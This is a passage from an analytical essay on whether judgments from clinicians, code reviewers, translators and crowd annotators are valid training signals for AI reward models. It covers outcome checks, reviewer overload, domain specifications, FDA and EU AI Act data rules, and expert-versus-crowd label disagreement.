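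The formula also describes Clinician B poorly. B refers every such patient, and no β above zero fits someone who usually picks the worse option, as with the raters who lean towards the longer answer. Weighting reduces the damage from this mismatch but doesn't remove it. A model could instead subtract a term from the drug's value to reflect how risky the clinician finds prescribing it. This term would be large for B and close to zero for A.

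### How the wrong clinicians can look capable

The calculation so far assumes that the developer knows which clinicians are capable. Singh and colleagues estimate capability, much as REALM does, from agreement with the model being trained, so the majority who override can come to look like the experts.

Suppose training starts with β = 1 for everyone. The best-fitting *x* is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so the model prefers referral. It gives the overriders' choice a probability of 70% and the capable clinicians' choice 30%. The paper doesn't specify how to turn prediction accuracy into κ, but the simplest rule would use these probabilities as κ. With β₀ = β₁ = 1, the overriders then get a β of 1.7 and the capable clinicians 1.3. After the next update, the model predicts the overriders' choice with 81% probability and the capable clinicians' with 25%, so each round makes the overriders look more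 capable because they are the majority.

Starting from the guidelines doesn't necessarily help. If the model begins with *x* = 1 in favour of the drug, it assigns a probability of 73% to the capable clinicians' acceptance and 27% to the overrides. The two values of β are then 1.73 and 1.27. Their ratio of 1.36 is below the threshold of 1.53, so the next update reverses the correct ranking.

A real system would have more evidence, because it would estimate κ from all of a clinician's decisions about heart failure. If the reward model is right about most other treatments, clinicians who choose badly among those will get a low κ and lose influence on this one too. Singh and colleagues also set initial values from credentials, experience and specialty, but these are weak guides. *Clinical inertia in the treatment of heart failure* describes a study in which 98% of cardiologists said they knew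 the European guidelines, but only 25% made recommendations that exactly matched those of an expert panel applying them.

Clinician C, who accepts nearly every recommendation, is a further problem. The system recommends whatever the reward model ranks highest, so the model predicts that clinicians will accept nearly everything. C's responses match that prediction, which makes C look very capable. Singh and colleagues suggest starting with low values of β and watching for clinicians whose responses hardly vary. But when the recommendations are good, a careful clinician like A also accepts most of them, so A and C could have the same acceptance rate. A developer could tell them apart by putting deliberate mistakes in some recommendations, as with the planted errors for programmers, but would have to use simulated patients.

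Capable clinicians sometimes share a mistake, perhaps because they trained in the same place. Giving their overrides more weight then makes the AI system learn the mistake faster. Singh and colleagues call this *amplification bias*. They also warn that capable clinicians may treat minority patients differently without a medical reason, and that their framework has no safeguard against learning to do the same. They consider such a safeguard necessary before any large-scale use.

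### What patients' outcomes can settle

Singh and colleagues address this problem with an outcome check. After training, the developer compares the model's preferred actions with what happened to patients whose data was not used in training. If those actions are associated with worse outcomes, the developer rejects the model and starts again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. The argument depends on this check because everything else in the method comes from the clinicians' own decisions.

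The check has to establish what caused an outcome, and comparing patients who got the drug with those who got a referral can be very misleading. Suppose there are 100 severely ill patients and 100 milder cases, and 30% of the first group and 10% of the second will be hospitalized whatever the clinician does. Clinicians refer 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the milder cases, and give the rest the drug at once. Of the 100 referred patients, 26 are hospitalized, compared with 14 of the 100 who got the drug. Referral seems to nearly double the risk, although it makes no difference in this example.

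Singh and colleagues recognise this and say that developers need methods from causal inference. One matches referred patients with similar patients who weren't referred. Another gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. Both would remove the false difference in the example if the records showed how ill each patient was.

These methods can adjust only for what somebody recorded. A context override is valuable because the clinician noticed something that isn't in the record, such as how breathless the patient looked, but this missing information also makes the comparison unfair. If clinicians refer patients who look worse than their charts suggest, those patients will do worse on average than others with similar charts. Singh and colleagues expect outcomes to confirm which overrides came from a lack of capability, since these should lead to worse results.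 By that test, a perceptive clinician who refers the right patients could look incapable.

The blood pressure trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning which doctors saw the alert. For the others, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared. Patients of doctors who saw the alert had significantly lower blood pressure after 180 days. This is good evidence that showing the alert helped, but it doesn't identify which of the 742 overrides were mistakes.

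Trials of single recommendations also need many patients. Suppose 10% of heart failure patients would be hospitalized during follow-up without the drug, and the drug cuts that by 26%, to 7.4%. Detecting the difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 1,800 patients in each group. A platform with 50 clinicians who have 200 patients each has 10,000 patients, and only some of them have heart failure. The developer could check a few important recommendations this way, but not every judgment.

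Some outcomes are never recorded. Patients see doctors outside the network or change insurers, and nobody may write down that someone can no longer climb the stairs. Singh and colleagues say that hospital stays and deaths are the easiest outcomes to observe and gradual decline is the hardest. They point out that good chronic care is supposed to prevent gradual decline, so the outcome check is weakest for the outcome they most need it to measure.

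When outcomes are missing or slow to arrive, experts can review the charts. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged 300 overrides without knowing how often each doctor overrode alerts, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.93). Chart review is less independent than an outcome check, because reviewers who follow the same guidelines can share a mistake. But reviewers can identify when a doctor ignored a dangerous kidney result, even if the patient was not harmed.

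### Recommendations that disappear

Once the reward model ranks a recommendation low, the system stops showing it, and clinicians can no longer accept or override it. Singh and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. Their overrides train the system to stop suggesting referrals. Some patients who needed a referral get worse, but nothing in the data links their decline to the missing suggestion.

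The usual measures don't reveal the problem. Clinicians rarely override the system, and the estimates of capability are stable. More data of the same kind won't reveal it either, because the system no longer collects the feedback that would.

Singh and colleagues propose comparing the system with clinical guidelines, monitoring which recommendations it has stopped making, and occasionally bringing back ones it ranks low. Comparing it with guidelines is the easiest check and would immediately reveal the error in the SGLT2 example. This check helps less with questions the guidelines leave open, where clinicians' judgment would be most useful. Bringing back a low-ranked recommendation also requires some care, because Clinician C would probably accept it.

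### Many decisions, few that matter

Singh and colleagues argue that only some kinds of medicine produce overrides good enough for this method. They look for settings with repeated decisions, a small set of important choices, observable outcomes, clinicians of varied capability, and payment that rewards results.

A clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would receive an estimated 2 to 3 recommendations per patient each week, or 400 to 600 in total. That is one every four to six minutes of a 40-hour week. In six months, 50 clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records. Repetition helps estimate capability because it shows how the same person decides about similar patients. But at that pace many responses are likely to be automatic, like the late approvals in Anthropic's study of coding agents. A hundred overrides from one clinician's habit are also much less informative than one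 override from each of a hundred clinicians.

The paper's estimate for important decisions is much smaller. Under payment for results, Singh and colleagues expect 500 patients to need 1,200 to 2,000 decisions a year that change the course of their illness, or 2.4 to 4 per patient. The other estimate implies 104 to 156 recommendations per patient a year. If both estimates are right, about 1.5% to 4% of the recommendations are important, and the half million or more records contain perhaps 12,000 to 20,000 important decisions. That could still be a useful dataset, but most of the records cover routine decisions.

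The method estimates clinicians' capability from differences between them, so their capability has to vary. In another illustration, 15% of experienced internists override the SGLT2 recommendation, compared with 55% of mid-career and 80% of early-career nurse practitioners. Singh and colleagues interpret the 15% as a sign that the recommendation is right for about 85% of the patients who receive it, and attribute the higher rates among nurse practitioners to a lack of capability. This interpretation holds only if the groups see similar patients and the internists think about the recommendation before accepting it. If a clinic sends its complicated cases to internists, the same recommendation may be right less often for their patients than for other clinicians' patients.

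### Whether payment has to reward results

This specification differs from others most in its condition on how clinics are paid. Under *fee-for-service*, a clinic earns more by providing more services, while under *value-based care* at least part of its income depends on quality or cost. A referral to a cardiologist adds billable visits under fee-for-service, so an override may reflect the clinic's income as well as the patient's needs. Singh and colleagues call payment aligned with results a "necessary condition" for learning what is good for patients.

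They accept that a clinician would almost certainly treat two similar patients alike, even if the patients had different insurance contracts. They argue that payment acts more slowly, by determining what a clinic builds and what its staff learn to do. A clinic that has always earned money from referrals may have no pharmacist to help with dosing and no routine for follow-up tests. This is plausible, and if it's true, a developer can't correct the data just by looking up each patient's insurance.

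The paper's clearest example of aligned payment is ACCESS, an experiment by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. ACCESS started on July 5, 2026, three months after the paper appeared. It won't cover heart failure, the condition the paper uses as its main example, until spring 2027, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*.

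Singh and colleagues expect ACCESS to give each patient a clear yes-or-no result every year. The actual rules, in CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, make that result harder to interpret:

- A patient succeeds only by meeting every required target. A patient with diabetes whose blood pressure falls from 160 to 145 meets the blood pressure target, although the clinical goal is below 130.
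- If the clinic doesn't report a required final measurement on time, the patient counts as a failure, whatever their health.
- A clinic can report success up to 90 days before the end of the year, and the patient still counts as a success if they get worse afterwards.

These may be sensible rules for payment, but a developer who used the results as labels would confuse patients who didn't improve with patients nobody measured. Each patient also gets only one result a year, after 104 to 156 recommendations by the paper's estimate, so the developer couldn't tell from the result which recommendations helped.

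The incentives aren't perfectly aligned either. A clinic can earn full payment if half of its patients meet their targets, so this part of the payment gives it no reason to help more than half, although CMS also publishes results, which might. CMS can reduce payment when too many patients receive certain substitute services for the same condition from other providers. This discourages duplicate care, but it might also discourage referrals that patients need. A clinic that held back those referrals would closely resemble the organisation in Singh and colleagues' example, whose system learned to stop suggesting cardiologists.

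Paying for results doesn't guarantee the records or skills that the method needs. Barr (2026) argues in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that value-based programmes have had mixed results partly because many organisations aren't equipped to measure and manage performance. A 2022 survey of organisations with such contracts in Medicare, described in *Use of Evidence-Based Practices for Care Management Among Medicare Accountable Care Organizations* (2026), found that they did not comprehensively use recommended practices for chronic care. CMS is still testing whether ACCESS works. According to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, it may randomly assign to a control group a small share of the people who try to enrol.

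Aligned payment therefore seems helpful but not necessary. It can remove one reason for a bad override, and it gives clinics a reason to measure patients at the start and end of the year. But a developer can get outcome data from a randomised trial, as Samal and colleagues did, or from ordinary hospital records. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for harm from drugs linked it to inappropriate overrides, and none needed a special payment contract to find this link.

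The paper's own model also counts against the claim. Singh and colleagues say the developer must compare organisations with different contracts to separate the effect of payment from that of capability. That comparison requires data from clinics whose incentives are not aligned. A developer who excluded those clinics could not tell whether a clinician referred patients out of inexperience or because the clinic had always worked that way.

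Even with such data, developers would have to decide what the reward model should learn. Singh and colleagues' formula defines an action's value, R, as including both clinical benefit and the economic context, so for the same patient a referral can be the better action under fee-for-service and the worse one under value-based care. Elsewhere, they write that the reward model should learn what is clinically correct for the patient's condition, which is a different target. A hospital manager might want a system that takes the economic context into account, but a patient would want one that learned what is clinically correct. To build that, the developer would have to measure benefit to patients separately from what the clinic earns.

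## How to justify conditions for a particular domain

Aligned payment is one of many plausible conditions that a developer could write into a *domain specification*, a document stating whose judgments the developer may use for training in one field, on which questions, and in what circumstances. To justify a condition, the developer has to show that without it, the judgments would mislead training.

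Educational testing has a method for arguments of this kind. Michael Kane, a specialist in the field, asks anyone who wants to use test scores to set out each inference that leads from a student's answers to a decision about the student, and to support each one with evidence. A use of the scores counts as valid only if its proponents have stated it clearly and the evidence supports it, so a single doubtful inference makes it invalid.

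### From a merged change to a retrained model

Suppose an AI agent submits a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to a piece of software. The maintainer, who is responsible for the software, accepts the change and merges it into the project. The company that develops the agent wants to treat the merge as a sign of good code and train the agent to write more code like it. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, separates four inferences, which apply to this case as follows.

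| Inference | From | To | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Someone or something merged the change | A maintainer judged the change acceptable | Records of who merged it and what they looked at |
| Generalization | This maintainer accepted this change | Qualified maintainers would usually accept such changes | Independent second decisions on a varied sample |
| Extrapolation | Maintainers would accept it | The code works, and others can maintain it | Later failures, reverts and repair costs |
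| Decision | The code is good | The agent should write more code like it | A comparison of agents trained with and without these judgments |

An exam is used to make a decision about the student who answers the questions. Here the developer is measuring the agent's code, and the maintainer is part of the measuring instrument, like a rater who scores an exam. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the selection and training of raters as evidence for scoring, and agreement between raters as evidence for generalization.

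Each inference needs its own evidence. For example, two maintainers could agree about every change and both miss the same security flaw. The developer also needs more evidence for some uses than for others. Merges might be enough to show which of two agents the maintainers prefer this month, but not to train a reward model that will score code nobody reads.

Kane's method can get complicated, and the Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* points out that this is a problem if it stops people from doing the studies. A developer can keep the method manageable by starting with the inference most likely to fail, which for merged code in 2026 is probably the first.

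### What a merge measures

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

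The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers came to cover about 84%. The merge rate fell much less, from 91% to 85%.

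A developer who interpreted every merge as a maintainer's approval would have made more and more mistakes. Out of 1,000 pull requests at the end of the period, the company merged about 850, but people had reviewed only about 680. So at least 170 merges, a fifth of the 850, involved no human reviewer, and at least 640 involved no written human comment. He and colleagues write that the merge rate indicates little about quality once "the gate itself has changed".

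People still reviewed some changes carefully, though. The share of pull requests with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, but total volume grew so much that their number rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. A developer who selected only these pull requests would have more examples than before, but they would cover a smaller share of the code. Training only on them would also probably over-represent code with problems, because a reviewer can read good code carefully and have no comments.

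Other studies suggest that this company isn't unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Longer changes may explain part of the drop.

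In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. A merge may therefore be weakest as evidence when the author knows the project least.

Even when a person reviews the code, their judgment may not be independent of AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This may well improve their reviews, but their approval then partly reflects the AI's output.

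### What reverts and later defects add

A *revert* undoes an earlier change, so it can be used to check how a decision to merge turned out. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that both measures miss undiscovered defects, failures in use and code that is hard to maintain.

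The developer can't use these company-wide figures to label individual merges. A count of reverts shows how often people undid changes, but to correct the training data, the developer has to link each revert to the change it undid. Some reverts have nothing to do with quality, for example when a customer no longer wants a feature. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it, and people may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code.

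Other outcomes cover some of these gaps but take different amounts of time to appear. A crash may show up within hours, while confusing code may cause no trouble until another programmer has to change it. A developer could wait six months before treating a merge as a success, or train on it sooner and correct the label later if needed.

### When reviewers have too much to review

A simple model shows how reviewer overload changes what a merge means. Suppose 90% of proposed changes are sound. Suppose also that reviewers who check changes properly merge 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the defective ones, while reviewers who don't check merge everything.

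| Share of changes reviewed properly | Merge rate | Merged changes that are sound | Rejected changes that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 97% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 64% |
| 20% | 97.5% | 91% | 64% |

In the last row, the developer learns almost nothing from a merge, because 90% of changes were sound to begin with. The merge rate has risen, and someone could easily mistake that for better code. Rejections are as informative as before, because only reviewers who look at the changes reject any. That would change if tired reviewers also rejected long changes without reading them.

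An overloaded project could stop counting merges as approvals and keep using rejections. When a reviewer sends a change back and later accepts a revised version, the two versions also form a preference pair, which is more informative than the merge alone because the reviewer looked closely enough to request a revision.

### What the specification should contain

The problems with merges suggest what a specification has to settle. The entries below are examples for AI-written code.

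| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The change does what the request asked, and other programmers can maintain it |
| Eligible raters | Maintainers who have worked on that part of the software |
| Information available | The whole change, the test results and the original request |
| Incentives | Reviewers have no target for merges, and authors can't approve their own changes |
| Independence from the AI | The reviewer records a decision before reading any AI review |
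| Outcome check | Failures, linked reverts and repair time over six months |
| Excluded cases | Automatic merges, emergency fixes and duplicate proposals |
| Trigger for revision | Reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors, or a new agent makes different kinds of mistakes |

The company in He and colleagues' study would not have met several of these conditions. Its public target rewarded merging, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. He and colleagues checked whether authors had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found instead that the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. But a target can also affect reviewers, who may be reluctant to delay a colleague's merges. The revert rate stayed stable, which is some evidence against this, but weak evidence if fewer people were looking for faults.

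The 70% threshold is arbitrary until the developer has data. It should be the level below which merged changes start to fail noticeably more often.

### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

A condition is necessary if the judgments can't support the intended use without it, whatever else the developer does. It is helpful if it improves the data but something else could have the same effect. Some conditions are logically necessary. A developer who hasn't named a target can't say what would count as an error, and a reviewer who couldn't see the code can't provide evidence about it. Requiring reviewers to have ten years' experience isn't logically necessary, because newer reviewers with good automated tests might do just as well.

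Justifying most conditions requires an experiment. The developer trains one agent on judgments that meet the condition and another on the same number of judgments collected without it, then assigns new tasks to the two agents at random. A third agent should train on all the judgments, because an agent trained on a larger, less careful dataset may still write better code than one trained on a small, strict dataset.

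The developer should compare the agents on an outcome that the raters did not supply, such as failures in use. Merge rates are unsuitable because an agent trained on lenient reviewers' approvals could get a high merge rate from those same reviewers.

Such experiments can be large. If 10% of one agent's changes later need repair and 8% of the other's do, an experiment needs about 3,200 changes from each agent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could run this test, but a small project could not.

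If a large enough test finds no difference, the condition isn't necessary for that target. If the agent trained under the condition does better, the condition helps, but the developer should still try substitutes before calling it necessary, such as giving hasty approvals less weight instead of discarding them.

### Expert annotation in machine translation

Translation researchers have run part of this comparison, varying who evaluated the translations but not retraining the systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations on the same 0–6 scale, and both groups could see the whole document. The ten Chinese-to-English translations included two by people, which professionals ranked first and second and crowdworkers ranked second and seventh. Each passage had three professional ratings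 but only one crowdworker rating, so random error may explain part of the difference.

A separate group of professionals used a more detailed method, *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), in which they marked each error and recorded its type and severity. A major error usually adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so a passage with two major errors and three minor ones scores 13. The scoring inference is unusually easy to inspect because anyone can see which errors produced the score and reweight them for a different purpose.

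The weights have less support. Freitag and colleagues chose 5 points for a major error because that weight best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They did not measure whether a major error harms readers five times as much as a minor one.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines a *reference standard* as "the best available representative truth" for establishing each patient's condition. Companies may use a reference standard in training, testing or both. If the standard relies on clinicians' evaluations, the FDA asks for the grading protocol, the information the clinicians had, their number and qualifications, and how much their judgments varied. It also asks about uncertainty and unclear cases, and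 recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions.

The guidance is still a draft and doesn't bind anyone. The FDA had it on its "B-list" for fiscal 2026, and on October 1, 2026 made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

For devices that use generative AI, the FDA has published only a discussion paper, which its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to DHInsights, the paper suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". That could work for a diagnosis, but it would be harder to apply to the three psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers, because they had no consensus and the median would just be one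 psychiatrist's approach.

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used in high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers annotation and labelling and requires developers to formulate their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This comes close to a legal duty to answer Coyne's first question, what a judgment stands for. Developers must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a clinical system stops making recommendations that clinicians override.

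These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them from August 2, 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by safety legislation.

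| | FDA draft guidance | MQM in Freitag and colleagues' study | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The patient's true condition | Errors in a translation | The developer has to state it |
| Raters | Report their number, qualifications and variability | Professional translators who are native speakers of the target language | No specific rule |
| Independence | Annotators don't see one another's decisions | Anonymous systems in random order | Examine biases from feedback loops |
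| Check on the judgments | Separate test data, generally from other clinical sites | Agreement between annotators | Look for errors, gaps and biases |

None of the three requires running the experiment with and without a condition. The FDA comes closest to requiring an outside check, but clinicians' judgments can supply the reference standard for the test data too.

### Keeping a record of how feedback changed the system

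To test or revise a specification, a developer must know which judgments affected which version of the system. According to the German technology association VDE, Annex IV of the AI Act requires traceability and records of labelling and cleaning procedures.

*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) offers a more detailed template. A log begins with the existing data, models and performance measures. Each record states whom the developer consulted and why, what information those people saw and what they said. It also lists the updates the developer considered, where and when each took place, why the developer chose it and how it affected performance. A final summary describes the system after all the updates.

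For merged code, such a record could show that the developer removed automatic merges in May, retrained the agent, and saw failures in use fall from 10% to 8%. If reviewers later turned out to have been overloaded since March, the developer would know which versions to recheck. Nobody could write a record for each of a million clicks, but Barker and colleagues let practitioners combine several people's feedback in one record, and writing one for each version of the specification would be manageable.

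### Experts who certify experts

A profession can end up choosing the raters, writing their guidelines and deciding whether the results are good. No check inside the profession will then catch a mistake that the whole profession shares. The FDA's draft has a version of this problem, because it relies on evidence from current practice in the medical and regulatory communities to validate a reference standard.

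An outcome from outside the profession can reveal the mistake. Freitag and colleagues mention a 2016 proposal to test translations by reading comprehension. Such a test compares how well readers of different translations answer questions about the text, so the result doesn't depend on any translator's opinion. Planted errors are less independent, since somebody has to decide what counts as an error, but they show whether raters can find mistakes that the profession already recognises.

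Questions of value, such as how to weigh a user's independence against their safety, have no such outcome, so more evidence can't remove the circularity. The developer still has to decide whose judgment counts.

Professionals may also have something to gain from their judgments. Translators benefit if human translation looks better than machine translation, and in Freitag and colleagues' study they ranked human translation first. Even when the systems' names are hidden, an experienced translator might recognise a machine's style. AI companies have the opposite interest, so letting them write the specification instead wouldn't solve the problem. If a profession insists that only its licensed members can be raters, running the experiment with and without that condition can show whether the licence improves anything.

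### Few raters and many items

Expert samples are often small. Freitag and colleagues used six professionals for each language pair and method, and in the MQM study each annotated roughly 7,000 to 10,000 passages. The design reduced some of the risk of using so few raters. Every rater judged all ten systems on the same documents, so a strict rater didn't put any one system at a disadvantage. The documents also rotated among all 20 possible groups of three raters.

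This doesn't help if the six share a taste, such as a preference for literal translation. Suppose the number of points translators would take off for free translation has a standard deviation of 1. The average for six randomly chosen translators will typically differ from the profession's average by about 0.4 points (1/√6), even if each of them rates more passages. A developer has to add raters to reduce this error, preferably from other workplaces. For similar reasons, the FDA's draft says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data.

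### When the AI outgrows its raters

A condition can also stop being sufficient as the AI improves. Freitag and colleagues noted in 2021 that inexperienced raters can give useful ratings when machine translation is poor, but that their ratings may become too noisy to be useful as quality rises. Professionals now have a similar difficulty.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared repeated expert annotations of translations from 2023. Agreement on the scores was well below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. The F1 score for overlap between different annotators' markings was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors and only 0.10 for passages with no errors. Minor errors matter more as systems improve, because they increasingly distinguish the best systems from one another.

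AI assistance may help annotators, but it makes their judgments less independent. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators revised earlier annotations, some made by people and some by software. Almaghout and colleagues cite research in which revising automatic annotations revealed missed errors and saved up to 12% of the time. They also cite a study in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per passage with AI assistance, compared with 0.5 without it. The additional marks could be real errors that people had overlooked or false alarms that they accepted from the AI. Including planted errors and error-free passages would help tell these apart.

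For some targets, the AI may become as good as the experts. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that finds translation errors at expert level for about a twentieth of the cost. That level is measured against experts' annotations, so the result doesn't show whether the evaluator can find errors that experts miss. But if the evaluator also does well on a check that doesn't rely on those annotations, such as reading comprehension, paying experts to mark ordinary errors would add little to the training data.

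A specification should therefore have an expiry date as well as triggers for revision.

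## Domain-specific feedback compared with general-purpose preference data

Writing and testing a specification takes a lot of work. It is easier for developers to use *general-purpose preference data*, in which a broad pool of raters compares answers on many topics under one set of instructions. The table shows feedback from clinicians or software maintainers alongside paid comparisons of chatbot answers.

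| | Domain-specific feedback | General-purpose preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One question, such as whether this patient should get this drug | Overall quality, which mixes accuracy, tone, length and safety |
| Raters | Fairly few people, with training in the field | Hundreds or thousands of people, some of them specialists |
| Information | The case and its history, sometimes including facts that nobody wrote down | The prompt, two answers and sometimes a web search |
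| Stakes | A mistake can harm a patient or break software | A mistake has no immediate effect on anyone |
| Incentives | Liability, workload, targets and the organisation's income | Pay, and the risk of losing the work |
| Outcome check | Possible, but slow and hard to interpret | Rare, except for questions with known answers |
| Coverage | Detailed, but limited to cases that come up at work | Many topics and languages, with few examples of each specialised one |
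| Cost | High if experts label data, low if the data come from work they do anyway | Low enough for several people to judge the same pair |
| Privacy | Often patient records or confidential code | Mostly prompts that people shared, which can still contain personal details |

Higher stakes don't always improve judgment. A clinician who could harm a patient has reason to think carefully, but also to be defensive and refer the patient to somebody else. An annotator has less reason to be either careful or defensive.

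### How a general-purpose dataset is made

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. The prompts come from collections of real chatbot conversations, and two of 17 language models answered each one. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared the answers. Specialists supplied 54% of the comparisons. They needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for code, or fluency for languages other than English.

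Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the web but not use a language model. Wang and colleagues then dropped every comparison in which someone had called both answers invalid. From each of the rest, they kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those three differed widely.

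The remaining judgments have a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, but the cleaning produced some of that agreement. If five annotators give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative scores favour the first answer, the procedure keeps only 1, 2 and 2. The remaining scores show near-perfect agreement that the second answer is better, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. Dropping the other two scores may remove mistakes on a question of fact, but on a question of taste it removes the minority's preferences.

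The instructions given to specialists also affect what their labels measure. The software engineers had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels chose correctly on 65.5% of the coding items in RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 68.5% for one trained only on the science group's labels. Wang and colleagues suspect the engineers' labels did worse because RM-Bench tests only whether code is correct. Those labels may be better evidence of which code programmers want to work with than of which code is correct.

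### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much labels change when different people provide them. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha's main analysis covers the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts gave different labels to 30.5% of 246 such comparisons and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

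Ordinary inconsistency among raters could explain much of this. Two experts who judged the same MultiPref comparison disagreed half of the time. Suppose all four raters came from one group, and each independently chose the group's most common label two thirds of the time and each of the other two labels one sixth of the time. Two raters would then disagree half of the time, as the experts did. When the raters within each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs would still choose different labels on about 20% of those items and opposite winners on up to 10%. Jha's figures therefore show how much labels change when a developer hires different people, but not how much of the change comes from expertise.

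Physicians provide somewhat clearer evidence that experts judge differently. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three physicians relabel each of 7,034 medical comparisons from general-purpose datasets. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed on average about 70% of the time. They matched the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time. But many of the original labels came from the users who had asked the questions. Those users knew what they wanted to find out, so their labels may be better evidence of whether an answer met their needs, even though the physicians' labels are probably more reliable on medical quality.

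### Errors that cancel in a ranking

Despite these disagreements, expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order in both of Jha's datasets. A ranking depends on each model's total wins, so reversed verdicts cancel out if they help each model about as often as they hurt it.

Disagreements between crowdworkers and experts that cancel out in a ranking may not cancel out in training, because a reward model learns from the text of each answer. Suppose models X and Y meet in 100 comparisons, and each gives the longer answer in 50. Crowdworkers reverse five of the experts' verdicts in each half, always in favour of the longer answer. X gains five wins and loses five, so the ranking stays the same. But the training data has ten more pairs in which the longer answer won, so the reward model learns to score long answers higher. Jha did not train any reward models and presents this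 effect as a conjecture.

Isolated errors probably do less harm, because a reward model doesn't copy every label. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model trained on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data. Even after training, the model gave a higher score to the answer that people had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 tended to disagree with the human label on those pairs, so some of the labels may have been mistakes that the reward model didn't learn.

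Jha also warns that rankings can be less stable than this result suggests. Switching rater groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 38% chance that this pair would swap places, but only a 28% chance of any change in the ranking of the six models. These estimates are inconsistent, because a swap by that pair is itself a change. For ten evenly spaced models, Jha estimates an 86% chance of a change. The exact figures are doubtful, but a leaderboard is more sensitive to who the raters are when many models have similar win rates.

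### The case for general-purpose data

People ask chatbots about almost anything, and no set of professional records covers all of it. With general-purpose data, the developer also controls the comparison: they choose both answers, randomise their positions, and can show the same pair to five people or repeat it a month later. A clinician, by contrast, decides once about a patient whose condition then changes, and usually no colleague judges the same case.

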